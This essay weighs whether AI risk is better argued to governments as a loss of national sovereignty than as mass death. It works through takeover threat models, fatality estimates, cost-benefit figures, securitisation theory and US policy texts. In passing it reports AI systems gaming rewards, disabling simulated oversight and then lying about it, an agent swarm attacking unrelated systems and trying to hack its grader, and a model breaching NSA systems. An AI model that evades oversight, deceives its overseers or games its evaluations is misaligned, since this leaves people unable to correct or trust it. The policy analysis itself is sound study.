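# Presenting AI risk to governments as a threat to national sovereignty instead of mass death

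## Why the number of deaths matters to the case for AI safety, and what sovereignty means

AI safety policy covers what governments do to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, including systems that their makers might fail to control. People who want governments to act on that danger have often argued that it could cause mass death. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recounts. The deaths argument is the case for AI safety policy based on the expected number of people killed. Some advocates instead make the sovereignty argument, which is that an AI system that escaped human control would end the state's control over its territory, laws and use of force, however many people it killed.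 How much this adds depends partly on how much weaker the deaths argument becomes if many people would survive, which we can work out with ordinary government arithmetic.

### How an AI system could come to hold power

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Small cases are common because developers train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards higher scores, and the score rarely captures everything they want. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, mention a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a model that had learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. Failures like these have done little harm because people could switch the system off or change its training.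 The worry is about systems that people could no longer switch off or retrain, above all superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, sets out the usual argument for why an AI system would seek power. Some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals would gather them. Bales does not expect AI to seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility is serious enough to examine.

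Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Official definitions differ over how permanent this must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes scenarios in which people passively cede control without an AI system seizing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue, in an abstract that appears in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that people could lose influence gradually, without any coordinated bid for power, as machines become the more competitive choice for work and decisions.

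An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems gain lasting power over human institutions, whether or not people die. Experts disagree widely about its likelihood. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In one laboratory study they cite, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. By August the Singapore Consensus listed agents with high levels of cyber autonomy among the year's developments. In September Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that some agents had acted autonomously and maliciously, but judged that doomsday was not yet possible.

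### Extinction, mass death, and survival without power

An AI takeover could cause human extinction, kill a large part of humanity, or leave nearly everyone alive but powerless.

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent life, such as the ability to get food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, and it could affect even a well-fed person with a pleasant daily routine. Bales adds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

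*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) draws a similar distinction: if people can never regain control, the result could be extinction, but it could also be the complete and indefinite marginalisation of humanity. Scales of harm can easily miss the second outcome. Stix and colleagues graded loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both. They put extinction at the top of their scale but left out human disempowerment, citing its uncertain nature.

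How many people would die is guesswork, though some of the guesses come with their working. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), supposes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and estimates that around 50% of people would then die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of outright extinction. (Greenblatt counts as dead anyone whom an AI system rewires into a very different person without consent, so the 50% could include some people who are still breathing.)

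If AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep humans alive, they would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth on a scale that might boil the oceans. But sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and lose the systems well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a weak preference for human survival might be enough. That preference could come from training, or from a bargain with another party that cares about humans, possibly aliens. Greenblatt puts the chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient at about 70%. The takeover itself would add deaths, because a weak preference would not stop an AI system from killing people when that helped it win.

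Replies to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed both steps. One reader argued that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would buy peaches rather than spend 1% of the budget on apples. Another doubted that an AI system only a little smarter than humanity would leave billions of possible saboteurs alive when it could engineer a virus. A commenter on Redwood's site followed the same reasoning and put the chance that AI systems would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt later moved some way towards the critics, raising the estimated chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from roughly 25% to perhaps 35%. A RAND scientist, by contrast, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be hard to bring about.

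No AI takeover has happened, so none of these figures is based on data about one. People who have thought about the question disagree over most of the range, so a case for policy should not depend on an estimate at either end.

### What a government would pay to prevent the deaths

Governments have a method for putting a monetary value on a risk of death. Officials estimate how much people would pay for a small cut in their own risk, either by asking them or, more often in the United States, by measuring the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses the same figure for analyses with a 2025 base year, according to its *Departmental Guidance on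 Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose values it has since updated.

Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, an American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such an event, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost of the package.

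Shulman and Thornley designed their calculation not to rely on longtermism, the view that the welfare of far-future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Many voters do not share that view, and Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not sustain a policy based on its stronger versions. They leave out benefits to foreigners, and about $517 billion of the benefit they count goes to Americans already alive. The economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. He values a life at around $10 million, gives no weight to future generations, and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he models.

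Shulman and Thornley count every existential catastrophe from AI as killing at least 5 billion people, but the risk estimate they use also covers catastrophes that people could survive. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, and Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The error has a fairly small effect, because 5 billion of 9 billion people is 56% and Greenblatt's expected toll is about 50%. Even if the whole 0.1-point reduction in risk came from AI takeover, using Greenblatt's percentage would lower the benefit only from $646 billion to about $580 billion.

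A simpler example, purely illustrative, isolates the effect of the death toll. Take 340 million people, close to the 341.8 million in the US Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), and a value of $14.2 million per life. Let a policy cut the risk of AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points, and leave out discounting. The benefit is then

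340 million × 0.001 × $14.2 million × the share of Americans whom a takeover would kill.

| Share killed in a takeover | Expected American lives saved | Benefit of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |
| 50% | 170,000 | $2.4 trillion |
| 10% | 34,000 | $483 billion |
| 1% | 3,400 | $48 billion |
| 0% | 0 | $0 |

The benefit shrinks in proportion to the share of people a takeover would kill. Shulman and Thornley suppose that AI safety and governance work might cost up to $10 billion over the decade. In this example, a $10 billion programme breaks even if a takeover would kill 0.2% of Americans, or about 700,000 people. This share is an expected value, so someone who thinks a takeover would probably kill nobody, but allows a 5% chance that it would kill everybody, should use 5%, which gives a benefit of about $240 billion. The prospect of survivors therefore defeats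 the argument only for someone who is almost certain that nearly everyone would survive. The argument also fails if the programme reduces the risk by too little, but if everyone would die, lowering the chance of takeover by about one in 480,000 is enough to break even.

Expensive policies are more exposed. Greenblatt thinks it should make little difference to anyone's actions whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%. For cheap measures the arithmetic bears that out. But suppose a slowdown in AI development cost the US economy $2 trillion and bought the same 0.1 points. It would pass only if a takeover killed at least 41% of the population, so the choice between 25% and 90% would settle the matter. (A slowdown that drastic would presumably cut the risk by more, which helps its case.)

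Governments also do not apply the method everywhere. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on lives saved when it sets clean air rules for fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). An official who considers such estimates too uncertain for air pollution is very unlikely to accept them for an AI takeover.

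In the bottom row of the table, a country whose people all survive under the rule of AI systems shows no loss, because the formula measures harm only in deaths. An analyst could add lost income or property, but self-government has no market price.

### Sovereignty, sovereign AI and human control

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its independence from outside powers. This means that no rival body inside the territory can overrule the state's laws or field a force that the state cannot defeat, and that no foreign power dictates those laws. A state can have authority at home without independence abroad, or the reverse. Other states may all recognise a government that has lost half its provinces to a militia, and a government that firmly controls its own people may take orders from a larger neighbour.

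A complete AI takeover would end both. After a conquest another state holds sovereignty, and after a coup a faction of citizens does, but after an AI takeover no group of people would. This could be true even if little visibly changed. In the philosophical tradition that Bales draws on, domination requires only the ability to control people, whether or not anyone exercises it. A parliament that kept passing laws only because AI systems allowed it to would no longer be supreme.

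Sovereign AI is a separate idea, meaning domestic ownership or control of AI models, chips and data centres, usually as an aim of industrial policy. It protects a country from a foreign supplier cutting off service or changing the terms, but not from the model itself. A misaligned system trained at home on domestic chips could escape its developers' control just as an imported one could.

Human control of AI is also different from state control of a country. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who has it and at what level. In the paper's terms, a state is in control when it can decide on a law, see whether people obey it, choose how to respond to breaches, and act with enough force and reach to enforce its decision. If a company used perfectly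 obedient AI systems to seize the government, humans would still control the AI, but the state would have lost control of the country. A foreign government with equally obedient systems could cause the same loss. Conversely, if a tax office hands routine decisions to software that no official can follow in detail, the office loses some control at that level, but the legislature can still rewrite the tax code or scrap the software.

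Alignment, then, would remove one threat to sovereignty, but other people could still use aligned AI to threaten it. A minister who hears that AI endangers national sovereignty may think first of a rival state's systems, and the obvious response is to build better ones sooner. This raises the questions of how advocates and officials have used the sovereignty argument in strategies, testimony to legislators and proposed laws, and whether it encourages racing, in which states speed up AI development, or accept more risk in it, to stay ahead of a rival.

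## The argument from state control, premise by premise

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, gave a short and clear version of the sovereignty argument in 2026, as he retired from the House of Lords. *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which Browne worked on in government and in disarmament diplomacy. A nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown. Browne expects superintelligent systems to be able to do all three, so he calls them "threat actors in and of themselves", a term security officials usually reserve for hostile states, terrorist groups and criminal hackers. He adds that a technology no one can control would strip all states of their sovereignty, and that no state has an interest in anyone developing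 it.

The argument runs as follows:

1. States treat the loss of control over their territory, their laws and the use of force as a grave harm, however many or few people die.
2. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would take that control from every state, including the one whose companies built it.
3. So each government has its own reason to prevent such a system, whatever it thinks of other governments.

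These three steps do not yet justify a ban, because a government could accept them all and still build a superintelligence if it expected to control it. Browne therefore adds the premise that scientists see no technical means of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) adds the same premise. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, and expects superintelligent systems to be able to overpower any government's security forces. Much of the disagreement over policy is about whether the added premise is true.

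Browne also argues at length from the risk of extinction. He cites warnings from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and ends by urging governments not to engineer humanity's extinction. Miotti makes the sovereignty and extinction arguments in the same sentence. We therefore cannot tell from either essay whether the sovereignty argument would persuade anyone by itself.

### The adviser and the country of geniuses

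Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, approaches the same danger through a thought experiment in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He supposes that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Each of them is far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and they can take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. The country stands for millions of copies of a very capable AI model, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about.

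Amodei lists five dangers. The country might be hostile and able to dominate the world militarily. Terrorists might use its people as mercenaries. A dictator or a rogue company might own it and use it to gain power over everyone else. Even if it only traded peacefully, it could cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change could be destabilising. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably call the country "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

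An adviser can reach that verdict without estimating deaths or knowing what the geniuses want. Amodei points out that people worried about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union taking over the world, and sees no reason to worry less about a more capable "AI country". He answers the objection that the geniuses have no bodies by arguing that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, or pay people to do things for them.

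The analogy assumes part of what it is meant to show. A country is already independent, whereas an AI model runs on servers whose owner can usually switch them off. The adviser's alarm is justified if the owner loses that ability. Amodei thinks this might happen, but rejects the view that theoretical arguments alone establish that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable.

### Would a state mind a bloodless loss?

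History gives the first premise some support. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 killed no islanders and no British troops, and fewer than 2,000 people lived there. Britain still sent a fleet, and 255 of its service personnel died retaking the islands. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a similar point with an invented case. Country A builds a coal power station near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year in country B. If B bombed the power station, everyone would think that was insane. But if A fired a missile that killed five people in B, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility. Governments care about who does the harm and how, as well as how many people die.

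Both cases involve an attacker, but an AI takeover might not. Fortunato (2026) argues in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* that each decision to hand a task to an AI agent can be rational, even if together these decisions leave humans with formal authority but not effective control. States have centuries of practice at noticing invasions but almost none at noticing a gradual loss of control like this, so the first premise is weakest in such cases.

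The premise also doesn't specify whose loss it is. A government can have complete control of its territory, laws and armed forces, and use all three against its own people. Amodei says the people most likely to suffer from the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression are the Chinese, who have no voice in what their government does. Autocrats today need humans to carry out their orders, and humans sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit. Rulers would see an obedient superintelligence as the opposite of a rogue one, but their subjects might see little difference, since in either case they could never remove whoever held power.

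*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) includes "regime survival" among the things political actors may claim to protect when they declare a threat. Democracies have a version of this problem too. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026), Steven Cash, a former CIA officer, objects that sovereignty in a republic ultimately resides in the people, and he is uneasy about a president who presents himself as the indispensable actor in governing AI.

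An advocate can reply that the argument depends only on rulers wanting to stay in power, not on their being good. This is useful if the aim is to get the United States and China to sign the same treaty. A people can also outlast a bad government, which it could hardly hope to do with a superintelligence, though this reply is weaker if AI also makes dictatorships permanent.

Another option is to defend self-government instead of state control. Amodei did so in November 2026, after Axios reported a debate inside Anthropic about eventually handing some decisions to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". This argument is much easier for a citizen to endorse, but it gives a dictator no reason to act, so advocates who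 want every government on board have to argue from state control.

### Deaths that leave the state intact

Counting only deaths or only losses of sovereignty would miss some disasters, since a takeover could leave everyone alive and a pandemic could kill millions while governments stay in power. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critical response to Amodei's essay, puts the Covid-19 death toll at seven million, and no state lost its sovereignty to the virus. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning of a serious risk that AI will help someone carry out a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Nearly every government would probably still be in charge after such an attack.

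The choice of measure also affects how officials would rank present dangers. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Anyone worried about state control would find this extremely alarming. But Amodei ranks biological risks above cyberattacks, partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. An official who knew only the sovereignty argument might well move money from vaccines to network defence.

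The reply is that deaths and lost self-government are separate harms, and a takeover could cause both, so an analyst can add them together. States also owe part of their authority to keeping people alive, and a government that ignored a million deaths might not keep control for long. I think this objection succeeds if the sovereignty argument is meant as a complete account of what matters, but few of its advocates claim that it is.

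### Does the argument reach anyone new?

Someone sure no takeover will happen has no reason to accept either argument, because an appeal to sovereignty makes a takeover look worse but no more likely. The deaths argument is usually enough to justify cheap safety measures, so the sovereignty argument can add support for them only from a fairly narrow group: people who think a takeover is possible but expect almost everyone to survive it, and people who distrust casualty estimates altogether. For expensive policies, the group it could win over is larger.

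One reply draws on Amodei's thought experiment. Security advisers prepare for what a foreign power could do before they know what it intends. They can likewise start planning once AI systems might be able to seize power, without proof that the systems would try.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. According to Fortunato, about 1,200 agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and some eventually reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that agents can act together against their developers' wishes, but much weaker evidence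 that they could defeat an army or govern a territory, which the second premise requires.

The second premise also depends on the word "every". Suppose a rogue system wrecked one country's banks and power grid but did little damage elsewhere. That country's rivals might gain from the disaster, and the common interest that Browne describes would disappear. Browne and Miotti avoid the problem by arguing about superintelligence, which they expect to be too strong for any state. But governments can then accept their argument and still treat every weaker system developed before superintelligence as a source of national advantage.

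### Four threats to sovereignty

An uncontrolled AI is one of several things that could take away a state's control. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists rogue superintelligence alongside global tyranny by a single actor, war between AI superpowers, and the decline of nations that adopt AI too slowly. The table shows four threats to sovereignty and the policy each suggests.

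| Threat | Who would hold power | Policy it suggests | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | No group of people | Stop anyone, at home or abroad, from building superintelligence that people cannot control | Restraint everywhere |
| A rival state with AI | A foreign government | Stay ahead, deny the rival chips, share AI with allies | Can favour racing |
| A company or faction with AI | Executives, officers or a would-be dictator | Oversee AI companies and limit how governments use AI | Little direct effect on speed |
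| Dependence on foreign AI | The supplier and its government | Build domestic models, chips and data centres, or use several suppliers | More development, in more countries |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a nation with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their large advantage in computing power.

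Amodei admits that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states, and proposes slowing those states down by withholding chips, then using the lead to be more careful. In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down and the United States to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Fear of a rival has not led Amodei to favour maximum speed, but it does limit how cautious a country can be, because the lead eventually runs out.

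Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the lead is far too short and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Lifland would pause first, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

Other critics question whether the rival is such a threat. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that autocracy describes how a state governs at home, and that Amodei should ask whether China is aggressive abroad. It also raises the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look like aggression to another and set off an arms race. The adviser's habit of planning around capabilities justifies worrying about an AI whose goals nobody knows, but it equally justifies worrying about China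 whatever China intends. Chinese advisers can apply the same reasoning to the United States.

Stefan Bauschard argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that an AI lead would be decisive only if AI outweighed manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. The disagreement between Browne and Amodei seems to depend on this question. If the winner would almost certainly control its superintelligence, a rival's victory is the main danger and there is a strong case for speed. If the winner probably would not, the race determines only which country loses control first. Game theorists have tried to model the cases in between.

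Threats from companies and factions have less to do with speed. Amodei counts AI companies among the dangers, since they run large data centres and some could influence hundreds of millions of users. Amodei also worries about governments, because a handful of people might be able to command a drone army. One proposed safeguard would give a court or legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons.

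Dependence on foreign suppliers is already a practical problem. Miotti reports that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. Another country's government that relied on them would have lost them because of a decision made in Washington. The natural response is sovereign AI, which means more countries building AI. Browne agrees with the British government that AI sovereignty is key to the country's future, then tries to use the term for his own purpose by saying that true AI sovereignty involves keeping humanity in control of AI. A minister could agree with him and still go on funding data centres.

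### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In a 1998 book, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone persuades others to treat it as a threat to survival. They called this process securitisation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out the parts of this process, and Browne's essay illustrates them well.

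- **Who declares the threat.** The securitising actor needs enough authority to get a hearing, which a former defence secretary has.
- **What is under threat.** The theory calls this the referent object. Browne names British sovereignty, the sovereignty of all states, and humanity.
- **Who must accept the claim.** Browne's audience is the British government first, and then other governments. Until they accept it, he has only made what the theory calls a securitising move.
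- **What measures follow.** An audience that accepts the claim will tolerate steps that ordinary politics would rule out. Browne wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then build a coalition for a global ban.

A real danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for a securitising move to succeed. *Against Aschenbrenner* points out that white nationalist terrorism in the United States never provoked the same surveillance and policing as Islamist terrorism. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that a successful move is also dangerous, because a government with permission to take exceptional measures may use them against its citizens. This risk adds to the worry about repressive states.

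They also distinguish two ways of talking about security. Threat language names an adversary and justifies emergency action, including secrecy. Risk language describes more diffuse future harms and justifies precautions such as safety margins and regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled the themes in 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press, and counted how often themes occurred together. The theme of adversaries occurred with militarisation 18 times and with regulation once. The theme of catastrophe occurred with regulation 19 times and never with militarisation.

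These are small counts from one country, and one of the texts was Aschenbrenner's long essay, which may account for much of the talk about adversaries. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the table of four threats. Browne's phrase "threat actors" is threat language, although the adversary he names is the AI.

Even an audience that accepts the threat may not choose the measures the speaker wanted. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that they use similar rhetoric about AI as a threat but govern it quite differently. It attributes the difference to each bureaucracy translating the alarm into its own practices.

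### A threat to a country and a threat to humanity

An existential threat to a country could end it as an independent state. When the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991, nearly all its people lived on as citizens of other countries. An existential threat to humanity could end the species or permanently destroy its prospects. An AI takeover could be both kinds of threat.

The usual remedies also differ, and they can conflict. Governments protect a country with armed force, alliances and deterrence, while protecting humanity tends to require mutual restraint and some limits on sovereignty. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that reliance on national security and nuclear deterrence has left humanity exposed to nuclear war.

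The political scientist Nathan Sears looked for a pattern in ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. *Against Aschenbrenner* summarises his finding that efforts to protect humanity failed when the great powers did not agree to put the danger to everyone first, and instead treated the issue as one of national survival. In the 1940s, for example, the great powers feared losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb, and efforts to bring atomic energy under international control failed. Efforts on the ozone hole and biological weapons were more successful.

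Ten cases cannot show that the framing caused the failures. Nuclear weapons offered a huge military advantage and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer offered none. That difference could explain both how leaders talked and what they did. If so, AI looks more like nuclear weapons, and a better framing may not help much.

*Against Aschenbrenner* concludes that treating AI as a national security issue will speed up development unless people see the AI itself as the threat. Aschenbrenner's essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and presents China as the main danger. The sovereignty argument also appeals to concern for the nation, but it presents the AI itself as the danger. Whether it encourages racing therefore depends a good deal on whether officials keep seeing the AI, rather than a rival country, as the threat.

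Governments that do remember face another difficulty, because a ban would itself reduce their independence. States that signed would give up the freedom to build superintelligence and accept monitoring by others, to keep the rest of their sovereignty. Miotti wants an agreement based on "trust but verify", and points out that only a few companies supply advanced chips and that satellites can spot large data centres. But the governments that value sovereignty most may be the least willing to let inspectors in.

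## United States strategy documents and laws

American officials have treated AI as a national security matter in strategies, presidential memoranda, bills and offhand remarks. For each text, we can ask where officials thought the threat came from, what they said the country would lose, whether they mentioned deaths, and what remedy they proposed. The answers show which threats officials named in public, but not why they chose them. A president who cites foreign adversaries when he speeds up military AI may fear them, or he may dislike regulation and find them a convenient reason. Some of the record is also secret. Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex, and Donald Trump ordered another for the memorandum that replaced it.

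### A warning the State Department commissioned

The earliest of these texts, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), is among the closest to the sovereignty argument. The State Department commissioned this action plan from the company Gladstone AI, which delivered it in February 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall warned that someone might steal the most advanced American models and use them as weapons against the United States, or that the companies might lose control of their own systems. By loss of control they meant an AI so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact, even if nobody intends this. They blamed competition among the leading companies, which pushes them to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety.

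Harris and colleagues also mentioned deaths, but with little emphasis. In their executive summary, they compare AI with weapons of mass destruction and warn of "WMD-scale fatal accidents", while human extinction comes up in a footnote on the meaning of "catastrophic". Journalists gave extinction more prominence, as in TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. An official who read only the summary could have thought the plan was about weapons proliferation, while the public heard about extinction.

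Harris and colleagues proposed starting with export controls and temporary safeguards, followed by a federal agency with the power to license advanced AI, criminal and civil liability for the harm it caused, and an international agency to verify compliance. They described the trade-offs in terms of a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best in existence. Their example regime would keep this at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. Such a limit slows down everyone, including American companies, and Harris and colleagues admitted that excessive regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness. They also feared that countries would rush to build "sovereign advanced AI capabilities" and set off an arms race.

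The plan had no legal force. Its title page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not the government's.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Biden's position appeared eight months later in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25. Its policy section deals mostly with misuse, which could strengthen authoritarian governments, undermine democratic institutions and weaken the international order. In one sentence, Biden added that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. He also warned that the United States might lose ground to competitors unless it acted with "responsible speed". The policy section describes political and technological losses but not deaths.

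Loss of control is easier to find in the instructions to agencies than in the warnings. Biden told the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They were also to check whether it could, by itself, carry out malicious behaviour or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. A separate programme at the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks within 30 days of receiving a model.

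To speed up AI development, the same memorandum also ordered faster visa processing for foreign experts, simpler permits for data centres, and quicker purchases of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Biden argued that building the means to test AI would help preserve American leadership. The memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, well into Trump's second term.

### The race in 2025, and two texts from Congress

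Trump quickly changed the emphasis. On 23 January 2025 he ordered officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025). In its opening statement Trump called global technological dominance "a national security imperative". In the plan, the threat is that a rival, mainly China, gets ahead and the United States loses its dominance. The remedy is to innovate faster, build more infrastructure and remove regulations that slow companies down.

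The Action Plan also says that frontier models are poorly understood. It recommends research on interpretability, control and robustness because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. This is useful safety research, but the plan's reason for it is quite different from Gladstone's. The plan treats unpredictability as a fault that keeps the government from relying on AI systems, and does not discuss whether such a system might one day overpower the government.

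The plan continued to shape policy. An order published in December 2025 required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). To inform future legislation, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan in January 2026, according to the hearing charter (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026).

Some members of Congress were more worried about the AI itself. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope, pursuing goals its designers did not intend, or subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

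This definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because it does not require that control be hard to regain. Under the bill, a customer service bot that ignored a rule about refunds could technically qualify. A low threshold would let regulators hear about small failures before large ones, but a minister or senator who reads about a thousand "losses of control" in a year may stop associating the phrase with a threat to the state.

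The bill would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme and would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The bill lists the possibility that foreign adversaries might turn AI into a weapon as one of several risks, but its remedy is compulsory domestic testing.

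In December 2025 Congress wrote a milder version of the same concern into the annual defence authorisation act, which requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must forecast progress towards systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, and study what adversaries are doing. It must also write a policy for adopting such systems, governing them and reducing their risks. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The law is written on the assumption that the Pentagon will want these systems, so the committee can recommend safeguards much more easily than doing without the systems.

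### What "sovereignty" meant in American texts

The National Security Strategy of November 2025 emphasises sovereignty but does not list AI among the threats to it. It puts the survival of the United States as an "independent, sovereign republic" first among the country's aims and commits the country to protecting American sovereignty. The threats it lists are international organisations, foreign censorship, foreign influence operations and the manipulation of immigration. It mentions AI among the technologies in which American products and standards should lead the world.

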